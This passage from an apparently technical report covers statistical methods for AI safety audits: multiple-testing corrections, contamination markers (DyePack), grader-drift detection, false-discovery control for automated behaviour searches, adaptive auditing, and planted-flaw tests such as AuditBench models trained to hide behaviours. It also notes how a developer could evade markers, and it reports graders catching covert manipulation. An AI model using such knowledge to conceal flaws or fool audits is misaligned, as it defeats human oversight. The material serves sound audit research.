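| 2 | 14 | 0.0006 | 0.00128 | 0.00250 | Both |
| 3 | 12 | 0.0052 | 0.00132 | 0.00375 | Benjamini–Hochberg |
| 4 | 12 | 0.0052 | 0.00135 | 0.00500 | Benjamini–Hochberg |
| 5 | 12 | 0.0052 | 0.00139 | 0.00625 | Benjamini–Hochberg |
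| 6 | 11 | 0.0132 | 0.00143 | 0.00750 | Neither |
| 7 | 10 | 0.0311 | 0.00147 | 0.00875 | Neither |
| 8 | 9 | 0.0671 | 0.00152 | 0.01000 | Neither |

Without correction, the auditors would flag seven benchmarks. Holm flags two and Benjamini–Hochberg five. The third and fourth results miss their own Benjamini–Hochberg thresholds, but the fifth meets its threshold and brings them in. *Incoherent Values?* (2026), which applies the procedure separately to each language model it tests, gives an equivalent formula for adjusted p-values:

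q₍ᵢ₎ = min over j ≥ i of p₍ⱼ₎ · m/j.

For ranks 3 to 5, this is 0.0052 × 40/5 ≈ 0.042, just under 5%.

Holm never flags fewer benchmarks than Bonferroni, but with 40 benchmarks and few anomalies it rarely flags more, because its thresholds rise slowly. The gain is larger when many effects are real. *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (2026) reports 2,496 tests of whether asking a chatbot for one style, such as professional, changes another, such as friendly. Of these, 1,798 were significant without correction, 1,400 with Holm and 1,347 with Bonferroni.

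Benjamini–Hochberg is probably the better guide for investigators, since following a false lead wastes much less time than opening a needless investigation. But its 5% false discovery rate is an average over all models, including the many with no flags. If the trigger is a 5% Simes test, it escalates about 50 clean models per round, and every flagged benchmark on those models is a false lead. Investigators see only the escalated models, so the share of false leads among those they follow will be far above 5%.

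An overall test can raise an alarm even when no single benchmark stands out, as with Model B, where Benjamini–Hochberg flags none of the results. *Detection boundary and Higher Criticism approach for rare and weak genetic effects* (2014) describes the same situation in genetics, where signals can be too weak to identify individually but still detectable as a group. Auditors investigating Model B would have to look for a cause that could affect many benchmarks a little, such as a change in fine-tuning.

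### What belongs to the family

A correction for multiple testing depends on which tests count as one family. The auditors could group results from one model or from all models, over a month or a year.

Suppose each flawed model shows its flaw on one benchmark, where an uncorrected 5% test would catch it 95% of the time. Suppose also that scores follow bell curves of equal width, and that each month brings fresh prompts. A Bonferroni correction at 5% then gives these results:

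| Family | Tests | p-value needed | Flawed models found in the first month | Flawed models found in a year | Clean models escalated in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, one month | 40 | 0.00125 | 6.2 | 10.0 | 447 |
| One model, one year | 480 | 0.0001 | 3.4 | 9.9 | 48 |
| All models, one month | 40,000 | 0.00000125 | 0.8 | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| All models, one year | 480,000 | 0.0000001 | 0.3 | 2.9 | 0.05 |

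Correcting for all the tests run on one model in a year looks best unless false alarms have very serious consequences. It finds nearly every flawed model by December, with about a ninth as many false alarms as correcting each month's tests separately, but it misses about two-thirds of the flawed models in the first round. Correcting across all models guards against even one false accusation in the whole programme, which is stricter than necessary when an alarm only starts an investigation.

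Recent studies of language models also group tests into families according to the conclusions the tests are meant to support. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) corrects for multiple comparisons across the 16 tests behind its main claims and puts 24 robustness checks in a separate family. In an audit, the conclusion is that a particular model deserves investigation, which supports treating each model's tests as a separate family.

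A correction for multiple comparisons has to count tests that nobody reports. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, compared nine models' published scores on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. The main interest was in the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, but Chandrahas corrected for all 36 pairs because a ranking implies a comparison between every pair. Three of the eight gaps were not significant. An auditor who runs 40 benchmarks and publishes five must likewise correct for 40.

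The auditors need to fix the family of comparisons in advance, as they do the threshold. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) states that it fixed its family of eight only after the results were available. One of the eight failed the correction, with an adjusted p-value of 0.077, but could have passed in a smaller family.

Alternatively, the auditors can calculate one overall p-value per model and apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure across the 1,000 models. This limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of investigations that find nothing, which is close to what matters to auditors with a fixed budget. A 5% limit would be very strict. With a 50% limit, the programme in the example would escalate about three flawed models and three clean ones per round.

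Benjamini–Hochberg needs all the results at once, but models arrive throughout the year. Online procedures set a threshold for each new test using only the earlier results. One of them, alpha-investing, gives the auditors a starting budget of, say, 5%. If a model tested at level a passes, the budget shrinks by a/(1 − a), and each alarm adds back up to 5%. This works well when discoveries are frequent. If only one model in 100 is flawed, the auditors might spread the budget over the next 100 models and test each at 0.05%. In the example above, they would catch a flawed model only about 18% of the time, so the budget would usually run low before an alarm refilled it. Later models would then get weaker scrutiny because earlier ones had passed. A fixed yearly allowance for each model avoids this.

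### Benchmarks that are not independent

The 87% figure assumes that the 40 results are independent. Benchmarks that share questions or a grader can violate this assumption, because chance errors on one tend to recur on the other. Benchmark scores can also rise and fall together from one model to the next. This second kind of correlation matters when auditors set thresholds from the scores of clean reference models, but not when they test each benchmark against a fixed limit such as 1%.

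Evidence is mixed on how strongly benchmark scores correlate. *BenchScope* (2026) estimates that the 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, provide only about 1.1 independent signals, while the single category of BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, provides 29. *ProactBench* (2026) found that 13 of 15 pairs of existing benchmarks were significantly correlated across 16 models after Holm's correction for multiple comparisons. Safety benchmarks seem to overlap less. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), the median correlation between benchmarks for AI agents was only 0.22 across 18 models. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) found better agreement on concrete harms such as fraud than on privacy or political campaigning. The number of benchmarks is therefore a poor estimate of the number of independent chances for a false alarm.

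When test results are positively correlated, uncorrected testing usually produces false alarms less often than the formula for independent tests predicts. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions and compared all six pairs at the 5% level. Independent tests would produce at least one false alarm 26% of the time, but the simulated rate was 19%. A Bonferroni correction reduced this to 4.2%. Among six real models tested on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions, five of the 15 pairwise differences were significant before correction and three were significant after it.

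Bonferroni remains valid when benchmarks are correlated, but it can be stricter than necessary. If all 40 benchmarks always gave the same result, an uncorrected 5% test would escalate only 5% of clean models, and Bonferroni would cut this to 0.125% but make the test much less sensitive. Fisher's method can escalate too many clean models when benchmarks are correlated. If the benchmarks came in ten groups of four identical ones, T would exceed 101.9 for about 18% of clean models instead of 5%, or roughly 180 models per round instead of 50. Higher criticism also assumes uncorrelated tests. Versions of Benjamini–Hochberg built on e-values control the false discovery rate under any dependence between benchmarks.

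Resampling corrections estimate the dependence between tests from the data. Rahul and colleagues tested 738 subgroups at once, many of which overlapped. They made 2,000 artificial datasets that kept each identity's separate effect but removed any interaction between identities. In each dataset they recorded the largest standardised deviation across the subgroups, and they set the threshold at the level that only 5% of these maxima exceeded. If subgroups tend to deviate together, the maxima are smaller, so the threshold is lower.

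On separate synthetic data with no interactions, this method raised an average of 0.09 false flags per dataset. At least one appeared in 8.7% of datasets, somewhat above the 5% target. When Rahul and colleagues rounded the answers to whole points, as in a real questionnaire, that share rose to 20% because rounding created small interactions. The accuracy of the correction therefore depends on the quality of the artificial clean data.

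Auditors could do the same with clean reference models. They would run all 40 benchmarks on each model, record its smallest p-value, and set the threshold so that only 5% of the models would be escalated. As calculated earlier for a single score, they would need at least 59 models to be reasonably sure that no more than 5% of clean models would be escalated.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) compares correction methods in simulations where 3 to 20 AI systems answered the same questions. It recommends the Romano–Wolf resampling method for tests with at least 30 items. The benefit was modest, with Romano–Wolf singling out the best system on continuous scores 41.5% of the time, compared with 40.5% for Holm and 39.3% for Bonferroni.

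Arawjo advises against resampling when any system has fewer than five of the rarer outcome (passes or failures), because the false alarm rate can then exceed the cap. This advice would apply to much of a safety audit. A clean model with a failure rate at the 1% limit has fewer than five failures on 44% of its 500-prompt benchmarks, and a safer model has fewer than five even more often. Holm or Bonferroni is therefore safer for counts of rare failures, and resampling suits benchmarks with graded scores.

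### How strict to be

In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue for lenient correction for multiple tests, because strict methods such as Bonferroni can hide real risks. They ask researchers to report p-values both with and without correction. The experiments they propose measure harmful capability uplift, which is how much a model increases a person's ability to cause harm beyond what existing tools allow. They want at least 95% power at a 5% significance level, because overlooking a model that helps someone past a catastrophic threshold is worse than a false alarm.

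The objection to uncorrected flags is that investigators get too many to examine any model properly. Rahul and colleagues' audit is stronger evidence for choosing baselines carefully than for setting strict thresholds. On data with no interactions, a common rule for finding biased subgroups raised 66 false flags per dataset, but most of these came from a wrong null hypothesis. A better null hypothesis reduced the number to 0.03 per dataset under the same rule.

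The invented programme allows a more direct comparison. Each benchmark already meets Vaccaro and colleagues' standard of 95% power at the 5% level, and each flawed model again shows its flaw on one benchmark. After a single round, such as a check before release, the results are:

| False-alarm rate per benchmark | Clean models escalated | Flawed models found | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (no correction) | 863 | 9.9 | 1.1% |
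| 1% | 328 | 8.9 | 2.6% |
| 0.125% (Bonferroni) | 48 | 6.2 | 11% |
| 0.01% | 4 | 3.4 | 46% |

Bonferroni correction misses nearly four of the ten flawed models, a serious loss if the flaw could be catastrophic. But without correction, the auditors investigate 87% of all models, and the models they flag are hardly more likely to be flawed than models chosen at random. Dropping the correction adds about 220 false alarms for each additional flawed model found. At $1 million per investigation, that makes sense only if missing a flawed model costs more than about $220 million. Some flaws might cost that much, but no programme could staff 873 deep investigations a month.

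Vaccaro and colleagues wrote about experiments with human participants, which are expensive and usually test few hypotheses. With three independent hypotheses, the chance of a false alarm without correction is 14%, a reasonable trade for higher sensitivity. Following the same advice and not correcting would produce far more false alarms with 40 benchmarks and 1,000 models.

Adding prompts to a routine test is also easier than adding participants to a human experiment. Doubling the number of prompts on every benchmark would restore about 95% sensitivity at the Bonferroni threshold, but retesting only the flagged benchmarks would take far fewer prompts. The auditors could flag results at the 5% level, send fresh prompts for the roughly 2,000 flagged results, and escalate a model if a benchmark fails again at the 2.5% level. A clean benchmark fails both times with probability 0.05 × 0.025 =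 0.00125, which is the Bonferroni level. The programme would find 8.7 flawed models instead of 6.2, with the same 48 false alarms and only 5% more prompts. Retesting would not remove a grader's systematic mistakes.

The auditors can also lower the threshold for flagging a flaw only on the benchmarks where a miss would be worst. Bonferroni's guarantee holds however they divide the 5% false-alarm allowance among the benchmarks. If they gave half of the allowance to a test for help with biological weapons, that test would catch a flaw 91% of the time in a single round, instead of 60%. Sensitivity on each of the other 39 benchmarks would fall from 60% to 53%.

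## Trials of triggers with guaranteed false-alarm rates

Since 2025, researchers have tested triggers with guaranteed false-alarm rates on language models in several settings, and false alarms mostly stayed within the stated limits. The trials are weaker evidence about how often the triggers miss faults, because the researchers created many of the faults and made them fairly easy to find.

### Marked questions in a benchmark

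A developer can push a flawed model's failure count below the threshold by training it on the audit's questions. This can also happen by accident, since public benchmarks end up in the web pages that developers collect as training data. *DyePack* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model was trained on a benchmark, using only query access. It hides marked questions in the benchmark before release, much as banks hide dye packs among banknotes to mark stolen money.

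Each marked question contains one of several set phrases, such as "Go with your gut feeling." For each phrase, the benchmark's makers draw one answer option at random and list it as correct in every question containing that phrase, even when it is wrong. A model trained on the benchmark tends to associate each phrase with its option. To test a model, auditors ask it the marked questions and count the phrases for which its most frequent answer is the option the makers drew.

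A clean model has never seen the list. Whatever its habits, its favourite option for a phrase has a one in K chance of matching an option drawn at random from K. With B phrases, the number of matches follows a binomial distribution:

P(at least τ matches) = Σ C(B, i) · (1/K)ⁱ · (1 − 1/K)ᴮ⁻ⁱ, summing over i from τ to B.

Take eight phrases, ten options and a threshold of four matches. The terms for four, five and six matches are 0.00459, 0.00041 and 0.00002, and the last two are negligible, so the false-alarm rate is 0.50%. (One of the paper's tables prints 5.02% for this case, but its own formula gives a tenth of that.) Other thresholds would have the following effect on the 990 clean models in the invented programme:

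| Escalate at | False-alarm rate | Expected false alarms among 990 clean models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more matches | 57% | 564 |
| 2 or more | 19% | 185 |
| 3 or more | 3.8% | 38 |
| 4 or more | 0.50% | 5 |
| 5 or more | 0.04% | 0.4 |

These rates are exact because the randomness comes from the benchmark makers' own draw. Unlike the 500-prompt test, this test requires no assumptions about how often clean models fail or whether their failures cluster.

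However, the guarantee covers one model at a time, and all 1,000 models share the same list. Suppose many clean models tend to choose option A when asked to trust their instinct. An unlucky draw would put many of them over the threshold together. The expected number of false alarms would still be five, but most benchmarks might produce none while an occasional one produces hundreds.

Cheng and colleagues tested five open models with seven to eight billion parameters. They replaced a tenth of the questions in each benchmark with marked ones and trained the models for one pass on the altered benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, four of the trained models matched all eight phrases and the fifth matched seven, while the untrained versions matched at most one. In a preliminary experiment without marked questions, one pass of training on part of MMLU-Pro raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy on those questions from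 16% to 47.5%.

A threshold of four would have caught all five trained models in every experiment with eight phrases, though sometimes barely. On Alpaca, a set of open-ended requests where the marker was the opening sentence of the reply, Llama-2 matched exactly four. Catching five out of five models is also compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 55%.

The bigger uncertainty is whether the method still works when the benchmark is a small share of the training data. When Cheng and colleagues mixed 1,500 benchmark questions with 5,200 others, the lowest count fell to five matches. A benchmark that leaked into a model's original training data would be a far smaller share, and they lacked the computing power to test that. A developer who knew about the method could also search for the phrases and delete them. A low count is therefore weak evidence that a model did not train on the benchmark,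 but a high count is a good reason to demand the training records, which can show directly whether it did.

### Telling a changed model from a changed grader

The invented programme would probably use one language model to grade all the others. If the grader's supplier releases a new version, the scores of all 1,000 audited models could shift in the same month. The monitor would raise alarms, and the auditors would not know whether the audited models or the grader had changed.

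*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) addresses this with anchor items, a fixed set of answers that people have already scored. After every few new answers, the current grader scores one of the anchors again. Changes in the audited model can't affect these scores because the anchors are fixed. If the gap between the grader's scores and the human scores on the anchors changes, the grader must have changed.

Li runs one e-process (a running score that the auditors can check at any time) on the new answers and another on the anchors. If only the score on the new answers raises an alarm, the verdict is that the audited system has changed. If the score on the anchors raises an alarm first, or within a set number of items after the other alarm (which Li calls the guard window), the verdict is that the grader has changed.

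The trials used two datasets with human ratings, HelpSteer2 (chatbot answers) and TL;DR (summaries). Each run had 1,200 items, and any change started at item 300. Li repeated each condition 60 times and capped false alarms at 10% for each of the two monitors. The grader re-scored one of 200 anchors after every five items. Of the two real grader changes, one replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which moved average scores by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other kept the same model but told it to grade more strictly, which lowered some averages by up to 0.23.

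Li compared the anchor e-process with two older methods on the same anchor scores. The first, a rolling test, applies an ordinary 5% significance test to the most recent scores each time a new score arrives, which Li describes as standard industry practice. The second, Page–Hinkley, is related to CUSUM, and Li set its threshold using 60 extra runs without a change. In each cell, the first figure is for HelpSteer2 and the second is for TL;DR.

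| Method | False alarms with an unchanged grader | New version detected | Stricter instructions detected | Median delay for the new version (items) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling test | 75% / 67% | 73% / 83% | 73% / 83% | 130 / 168 |
| Page–Hinkley | 8% / 3% | 8% / 40% | 65% / 100% | 555 / 550 |
| E-process | 3% / 3% | 97% / 83% | 97% / 100% | 498 / 555 |

The rolling test's apparent speed comes with false alarms on most streams in which nothing has changed. In 16 of the 60 HelpSteer2 runs with a change, it raised its alarm before the change. This problem comes from repeatedly checking a p-value, and many companies may be using this tool. The e-process needed roughly 100 anchor scores to detect the new version on HelpSteer2, about four times as many as the rolling test.

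Detecting a grader change is easier than correctly identifying it as the cause of an alarm, because a stricter grader also lowers the scores of new answers and can set off the main alarm first. With a guard window of 300 items, Li's rule correctly identified the stricter grader as the cause in 110 of 120 runs on HelpSteer2 and in all 120 on TL;DR. Shortening the window to 50 items raised the number of errors on HelpSteer2 from 10 to 29.

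The number of anchors matters even more. Li also tried using only 50 anchors, scored once every 20 items, in runs with an artificial drop in the grader's scores. The rule then attributed the drop to the audited system in 48 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 58 of 60 on TL;DR, although only the grader had changed. With the full set of anchors, it made this mistake in none of the HelpSteer2 runs and five of the TL;DR runs. In an escalating audit, such a mistake could send hundreds of clean models to deep investigation at once.

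A finding that the grader changed does not rule out a decline in the audited system. The system had also become worse in half of the 120 runs with the stricter grader, where Li still counted "the grader changed" as the correct answer. Auditors would need to fix or replace the grader and score the system's recent answers again before closing the investigation. The main monitor also missed many declines on its own. With an unchanged grader, Li's rule correctly identified the system as the cause in 41 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 56 of 60 on TL;DR. Li created these declines by feeding in answers that the grader had scored poorly.

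Anchors of this kind can detect broad shifts in scoring, but rare grading errors can also affect the results of safety audits. In the earlier case, a rise in a grader's false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.15% pushed nearly half of the affected clean models over the threshold. At a 5% false-alarm rate, an e-process designed to detect exactly that rise would need roughly 28,000 anchor scores. The auditors could collect this many because one grader serves the whole programme, but 200 labelled answers would be far too few.

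### Checking what an automated search reports

Routine tests look for flaws auditors thought of in advance. To find others, auditors can have a language model question the audited model and report any patterns in its behaviour. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) of Google DeepMind measured how often such reports are wrong.

They tried five search methods on harmless topics, such as when a model writes longer recipes in French than in English, or when an image generator draws cats of a particular colour. They then retested each reported pattern with 100 new queries. Averaged over the tasks, the false discovery rates ranged from about 40% to 95%. On the text tasks, asking the model about its own behaviour did worst, with 93% of reports false, and an agent that kept a research log did best, with 27% false.

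Some of the false reports sounded specific. When asked about its weaknesses, OpenAI's image model gpt-image-2 reported that it often failed to complete symmetrical patterns if they were dense or had a dark background. It then succeeded in 99 of 100 new trials. An auditor who escalated because of reports like this would open many investigations into behaviour that does not exist.

Madras and colleagues first corrected the reports with e-BH, a version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure that uses e-values. Suppose the auditors allow for up to K claims and want a false discovery rate of at most α. They sort the e-values from largest to smallest, find the largest k for which

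E₍ₖ₎ ≥ K / (αk),

and report the top k claims. With K = 10 and α = 10%, the first claim needs a score of 100, the second 50 and the third 33. If five claims have scores of 150, 60, 30, 12 and 1, the auditors report two of them. The guarantee holds however the claims depend on each other. This suits an automated search, where one claim often leads to the next.

On the text tasks, e-BH brought the estimated false discovery rate of all five methods down to 2% or less. It worked less well on the image tasks. In the test of whether an image generator favours right-handed people, four of the five corrected methods had estimated rates of 17% to 29%, above the 10% limit. Madras and colleagues suspect that some of the claims were too poorly specified to test properly. If a claim is vague, the search and the later check may test slightly different things, which no correction can fix.

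The correction also reduced the number of true discoveries by 36% on average for the same number of queries. One reason is that half of the queries went to testing claims instead of finding them. Another is that converting p-values into e-values loses evidence. Madras and colleagues use the formula E = κ · p^(κ−1), with κ chosen in advance between 0 and 1. If κ is 0.5, a p-value of 0.0001 becomes an e-value of only 50. In the example with ten claims, a single true pattern would need a p-value of 0.000025, while the ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg procedure would accept 0.01. Madras and colleagues used a boosted version of e-BH to recover part of this loss.

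### Counting only the claims that were tested

Having to fix K in advance causes a further loss. In the example, the auditors allowed for ten claims but tested only five. If they could have used K = 5, the thresholds would have been half as high, and the claim with a score of 30 would also have passed.

K cannot be the number of claims tested by the time the search stops. The proof of e-BH relies on a false claim's score averaging at most 1, and it divides the sum of these scores by K. If the search tends to stop proposing claims after a false one gets a high score by luck, high scores will coincide with small values of K, and the false discovery rate can exceed the limit.

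Madras and colleagues' method, DISCO, avoids this by restricting what the search can see:

1. A language model chooses a claim to test, either a new one or one that is still open.
2. A separate language model writes a batch of new queries for that claim without seeing any earlier answers.
3. A statistical test, chosen before the claim's first batch, turns the answers into a p-value and then an e-value, which multiplies the claim's running score.
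4. The claim closes when its score reaches a ceiling (50 in the experiments) or after a fixed number of batches (three). The model that chooses claims learns only whether each score is in a low, middle or high range.
5. When the queries run out, e-BH selects the claims to report, with K set to the number of claims tested.

Within each range, the exact score of a false claim cannot influence how many other claims the search tests. That leaves the possibility that a false claim reaches the ceiling by luck. Madras and colleagues prove that

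FDR ≤ α · A + K_max · P,

where A is the largest average score that a false claim can have if it stays below the ceiling, P is the probability that a false claim ever reaches it, and K_max is the most claims the budget allows. In one of their examples, with α = 5%, 30 possible claims and a ceiling of 200, A is about 1 and P is 0.00006, so the limit is 5.2%. With more aggressive bets and a ceiling of 50, P rises to 0.0026 and the limit to about 12%, although a more careful calculation reduces that to 6.8%.

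The table gives the average number of reported patterns that held up in the new trials, with the estimated false discovery rate in brackets. The target rate for the corrected methods was 10%.

| Method | Text tasks | Image tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Research-log agent, uncorrected | 4.0 (27%) | 3.5 (53%) |
| Research-log agent with e-BH | 3.0 (2%) | 2.4 (10%) |
| Batch-by-batch search with K fixed in advance | 4.4 (1%) | 4.1 (0%) |
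| DISCO | 7.1 (0%) | 6.9 (1%) |
| Report any claim whose score passes 10 | 7.9 (1%) | 5.9 (1%) |

DISCO found about 60% to 70% more true patterns than the similar search with a fixed K, which is the fairest comparison. Its lead over the research-log agent is partly due to a different way of searching. DISCO's guarantee in these experiments was slightly weaker than a flat 10% limit because it applied only if no false claim reached the ceiling, a condition that had about a 97% probability of being met.

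The simple rule in the last row did about as well, although it does not control the false discovery rate. Madras and colleagues suggest it may be useful when nobody needs a guarantee. However, it exceeded its limit in their simulations, where true patterns were sparse. An audit programme in which 99% of models are clean is more like those simulations.

For a model with no flaws, every reported flaw is false, so the false discovery rate is the probability of reporting anything. A 10% limit could therefore send up to 99 of the 990 clean models to deep investigation. Lowering the limit to 2.5% would cap these false alarms at about 25, and it reduced DISCO's true discoveries on the text tasks only from 7.1 to 6.6.

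Two further limits matter for safety audits. Madras and colleagues used the same models for the search and the later check, so the check could miss a mistake that a grader makes consistently. The patterns they found also appeared within a few dozen queries. A search that stops testing each claim after three small batches would have little chance of confirming a failure that occurs once in 1,000 requests.

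### Auditors who choose each case as they go

Human experts often search in a similar way, trying whatever looks most promising after the last answer and stopping when they feel they have seen enough. Zhou and colleagues worked out what such an audit can establish. They define a failure mode as a group of inputs that makes up at least a share ε of all inputs and on which the model's accuracy is below a required level q. They then test two null hypotheses:

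- The model's null: accuracy is at least q on every group S with a share of at least ε.
- The auditor's null: at some point within a budget of m cases, the auditor's search settles on groups where accuracy is below q and stays there.

Rejecting the model's null raises an alarm, and rejecting the auditor's null means the model passes. The two nulls cannot both be true, because the auditor cannot settle on a failure mode in a model that has none. The auditors can therefore test each null at 5% without a Bonferroni correction and still keep the probability of a false rejection at or below 5%.

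Zhou and colleagues tried four e-processes for the alarm. The simplest bets on a fixed level of accuracy below q. If q is 85% and the auditors bet on 60%, a wrong answer multiplies the score by 0.40/0.15 ≈ 2.7 and a right one by 0.60/0.85 ≈ 0.7. The alarm threshold at a 5% false-alarm rate is 20, so four wrong answers in a row are enough to trigger it. The second version adjusts each bet to a running estimate of the model's accuracy. The other two are versions of the first two that correct for slow starts, in case the auditor needs dozens of cases to find the weak spot. They spread the starting dollar over bets that begin at different times, as some of the monitors for changing models do.

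Zhou and colleagues' main trial used 448 difficult science questions from the GPQA benchmark. They simulated the answers rather than having a language model produce them, assigning a probability of a right answer to each combination of subject and level and drawing the results at random. The required accuracy was 85%. Accuracy in chemistry was 25–40%, 50–75% or 60–77% in the faulty versions, depending on the size of the fault, and 92–96% in the sound version. An audit could not end in a pass before 40 cases and could use at most 250. They ran each setting 100 times.

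An auditor who knew where the fault was needed only about 15 to 25 cases to raise an alarm. This is close to what the betting rule implies, since in the example above, a system with a true accuracy of 60% reaches a score of 20 after just under 20 cases on average. When the auditor didn't know where the fault was, the best method was an adaptive one that retrained a small neural network after every answer to predict where the next failures would be. It detected the most faults when it used both the adjustable bets and the correction for slow starts.

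Two auditors with plans fixed in advance did much worse, and both often passed faulty models. One sampled all the known groups evenly, and the other learned where to look from 30 extra cases before the audit began. These misses are worrying because the fault was not well hidden. Chemistry made up 187 of the 448 questions (42%), whereas a dangerous flaw might affect a tiny fraction of requests.

The second trial used real errors made by a language model that a hospital system uses to extract facts, such as housing problems and drug use, from clinical notes. Human experts had checked 81 notes in 28 categories, which gave 2,268 comparisons. The model agreed with the experts 88% of the time overall, but agreement in single categories ranged from 58% to 100%. Zhou and colleagues set the required level at 83%, and 11 categories fell below it.

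An auditor who sampled these comparisons evenly would see 88% agreement and have no reason to raise an alarm. The adaptive auditor learned from the text alone to concentrate on the weak categories; the correlation between a category's accuracy and how often the auditor chose it was −0.84. The e-process with adjustable bets and the correction for slow starts again detected the problem most often. It also needed the fewest cases, apart from an auditor who knew the weak categories beforehand. This trial provides better evidence than the GPQA trial, but the evidence comes from one system, with 40 repetitions on the same notes.

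### Early alarms and late passes

A test can raise an alarm after a few cases, but Zhou and colleagues prove that it cannot reliably pass a model early. Any test that limits wrong passes to 5% has at most a 5% chance of correctly passing a model before it uses its full budget of m cases.

Two audits with a budget of 40 cases each can produce the same data for the first 39. In one, the auditor never settles on a failure mode. In the other, the auditor finds a failure mode after the 39th case and stays on it. A test that often passed the first model early would wrongly pass the second model early just as often.

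Wald's test could stop after 113 safe answers because it compared two fixed failure rates on one kind of prompt. An adaptive auditor may try a different kind of prompt next, and the answers so far give little evidence of how often the model will fail on it.

Even after the budget runs out, a pass takes more evidence than an alarm. With a required accuracy of 85%, each right answer multiplies the score for a pass by at most 1/0.85 ≈ 1.18, so the auditors need at least 19 right answers in a row. The earliest possible pass in the GPQA trial was therefore at case 58.

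The gap is much larger at the failure rates that matter for safety. In the invented programme, a clean model may fail on at most 1% of requests, so each safe answer multiplies the score by at most 1/0.99. Reaching a score of 20 takes 299 safe answers in a row, close to the 300 that the rule of three gives. With a budget of 40 prompts, a pass could come no earlier than prompt 338, but an alarm at the same 5% level could come after three failures in a row.

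Stopping early saves a programme little testing overall. Alarms shorten the audits of flawed models, but 990 of the 1,000 models are clean and need more than the full budget. The main benefit of early alarms is that auditors can open deep access to a dangerous model at once, without finishing the planned tests.

### When a weak auditor passes a flawed model

Both nulls are false when a model has a failure mode and the auditor's search never settles on it. Passing the model then correctly rejects the auditor's null, so the 5% guarantee does not limit how often such models pass.

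Suppose a model is 95% accurate on most inputs but only 60% accurate on a group that makes up 5% of them, and the required level is again 85%. Two auditors use valid tests with the same false-alarm rate. The first samples inputs at random and sees about 93% accuracy, so this auditor will rarely raise an alarm and will typically pass the model within about 100 cases after the budget runs out. The second suspects the right group and will raise an alarm after just under 20 cases on average.

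Zhou and colleagues prove that the two nulls become exact opposites as the budget grows, provided the auditor's search always ends up on a failure mode if one exists. Some search methods have this property in theory, but that doesn't guarantee anything about an audit of 40 or 250 cases. Zhou and colleagues warn against claiming that a model is robust because a weak auditor passed it, and cite a concern that poorly designed red-teaming may amount to "security theater".

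The guarantee against false alarms also depends on how the auditor finds cases. The theory assumes that each case is a random draw from a group with a share of at least ε, which was 5% in the trials. A red-teamer who writes the nastiest prompts they can think of is not sampling from such a group. Their alarm shows that the model fails on some kind of request, but it may be one that almost nobody makes. That would still justify deep access for a flaw such as help with biological weapons, but for a milder flaw the auditors would first need to estimate how common such requests are.

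An audit report should describe the search strategy and its budget alongside the false-alarm rate. To estimate how many flawed models a strategy misses, auditors have to try it on models they already know are flawed.

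## Experiments on models with planted flaws

To measure how often a test misses flawed models, researchers train a hidden behaviour into an open model and give the model to auditors who do not know what the behaviour is. A complete experiment also includes controls, which are models that went through similar training without the flaw. The share of flawed models that the auditors flag estimates the test's sensitivity, and the share of controls they flag estimates its false-alarm rate.

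Both estimates depend on correct labels, but a model trained to have a flaw does not always show it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and to avoid revealing it. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) checked 13 models from a smaller version of the set, built on Qwen3-14B. They gave each model prompts that should bring out its documented behaviour. A model passed if it showed the behaviour more than half the time and far more often than the original Qwen3-14B did. Seven of the 13 passed. The six that failed included models trained to flatter users, defer to them or favour Russian interests.

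Suppose a test flags six of these 13 models, all among the seven that passed the check. Its sensitivity is 46% if every label counts, but 86% if only the confirmed ones do. Neither figure is clearly right. A model that failed the check may still have a weak form of its flaw, and excluding it would then overstate the test's sensitivity. The main AuditBench results come from models built on a larger base model, Llama 3.3 70B. Sheshadri and colleagues found that all of these models showed their planted behaviours more strongly than the base model did.

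### Grading single answers

Most routine tests use a language model to grade answers. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, measured how well such graders detect covert attempts to steer a user. They defined ten kinds of hidden intention, including undisclosed advertising, invented consensus, emotional pressure and insecure code. They generated 400 prompts for each kind, 4,000 in all, and had two small models answer them. Half of the prompts touched on a topic that triggered the manipulation. The other half did not, and the ordinary answers they got from the same systems served as controls.

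Ten language models graded the answers under two conditions. In one, the instructions described the kind of manipulation to look for. In the other, the models had to judge only whether the answer was manipulative in any way. The table gives average error rates for four of the graders.

| Grader | False alarms, told what to look for | Misses, told | False alarms, not told | Misses, not told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
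| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 12% | 19% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15% | 7% | 66% | 2% |
| o3 | 10% | 22% | 3% | 52% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 8% | 15% | 4% | 40% |

Without a description, Claude Opus 4 flagged two-thirds of the harmless answers, while o3 missed half of the manipulative ones. Part of this difference comes from the graders' different cut-offs, but all four graders also became worse at distinguishing harmless answers from manipulative ones.

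Srivastav and colleagues also gave three graders all ten descriptions at once. Compared with giving no description, this reduced misses but led all three graders to raise more false alarms. For GPT-4.1, misses fell from 20% to 9% and false alarms rose from 19% to 29%. A longer list of suspicions gives a grader more chances to find one that seems to fit, much as running more benchmarks gives a clean model more chances to fail.

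Incomplete labels may explain some of these false alarms, but they cannot explain the misses. An answer can contain a second kind of manipulation that its label does not mention, and the study then marks a grader wrong for flagging it.

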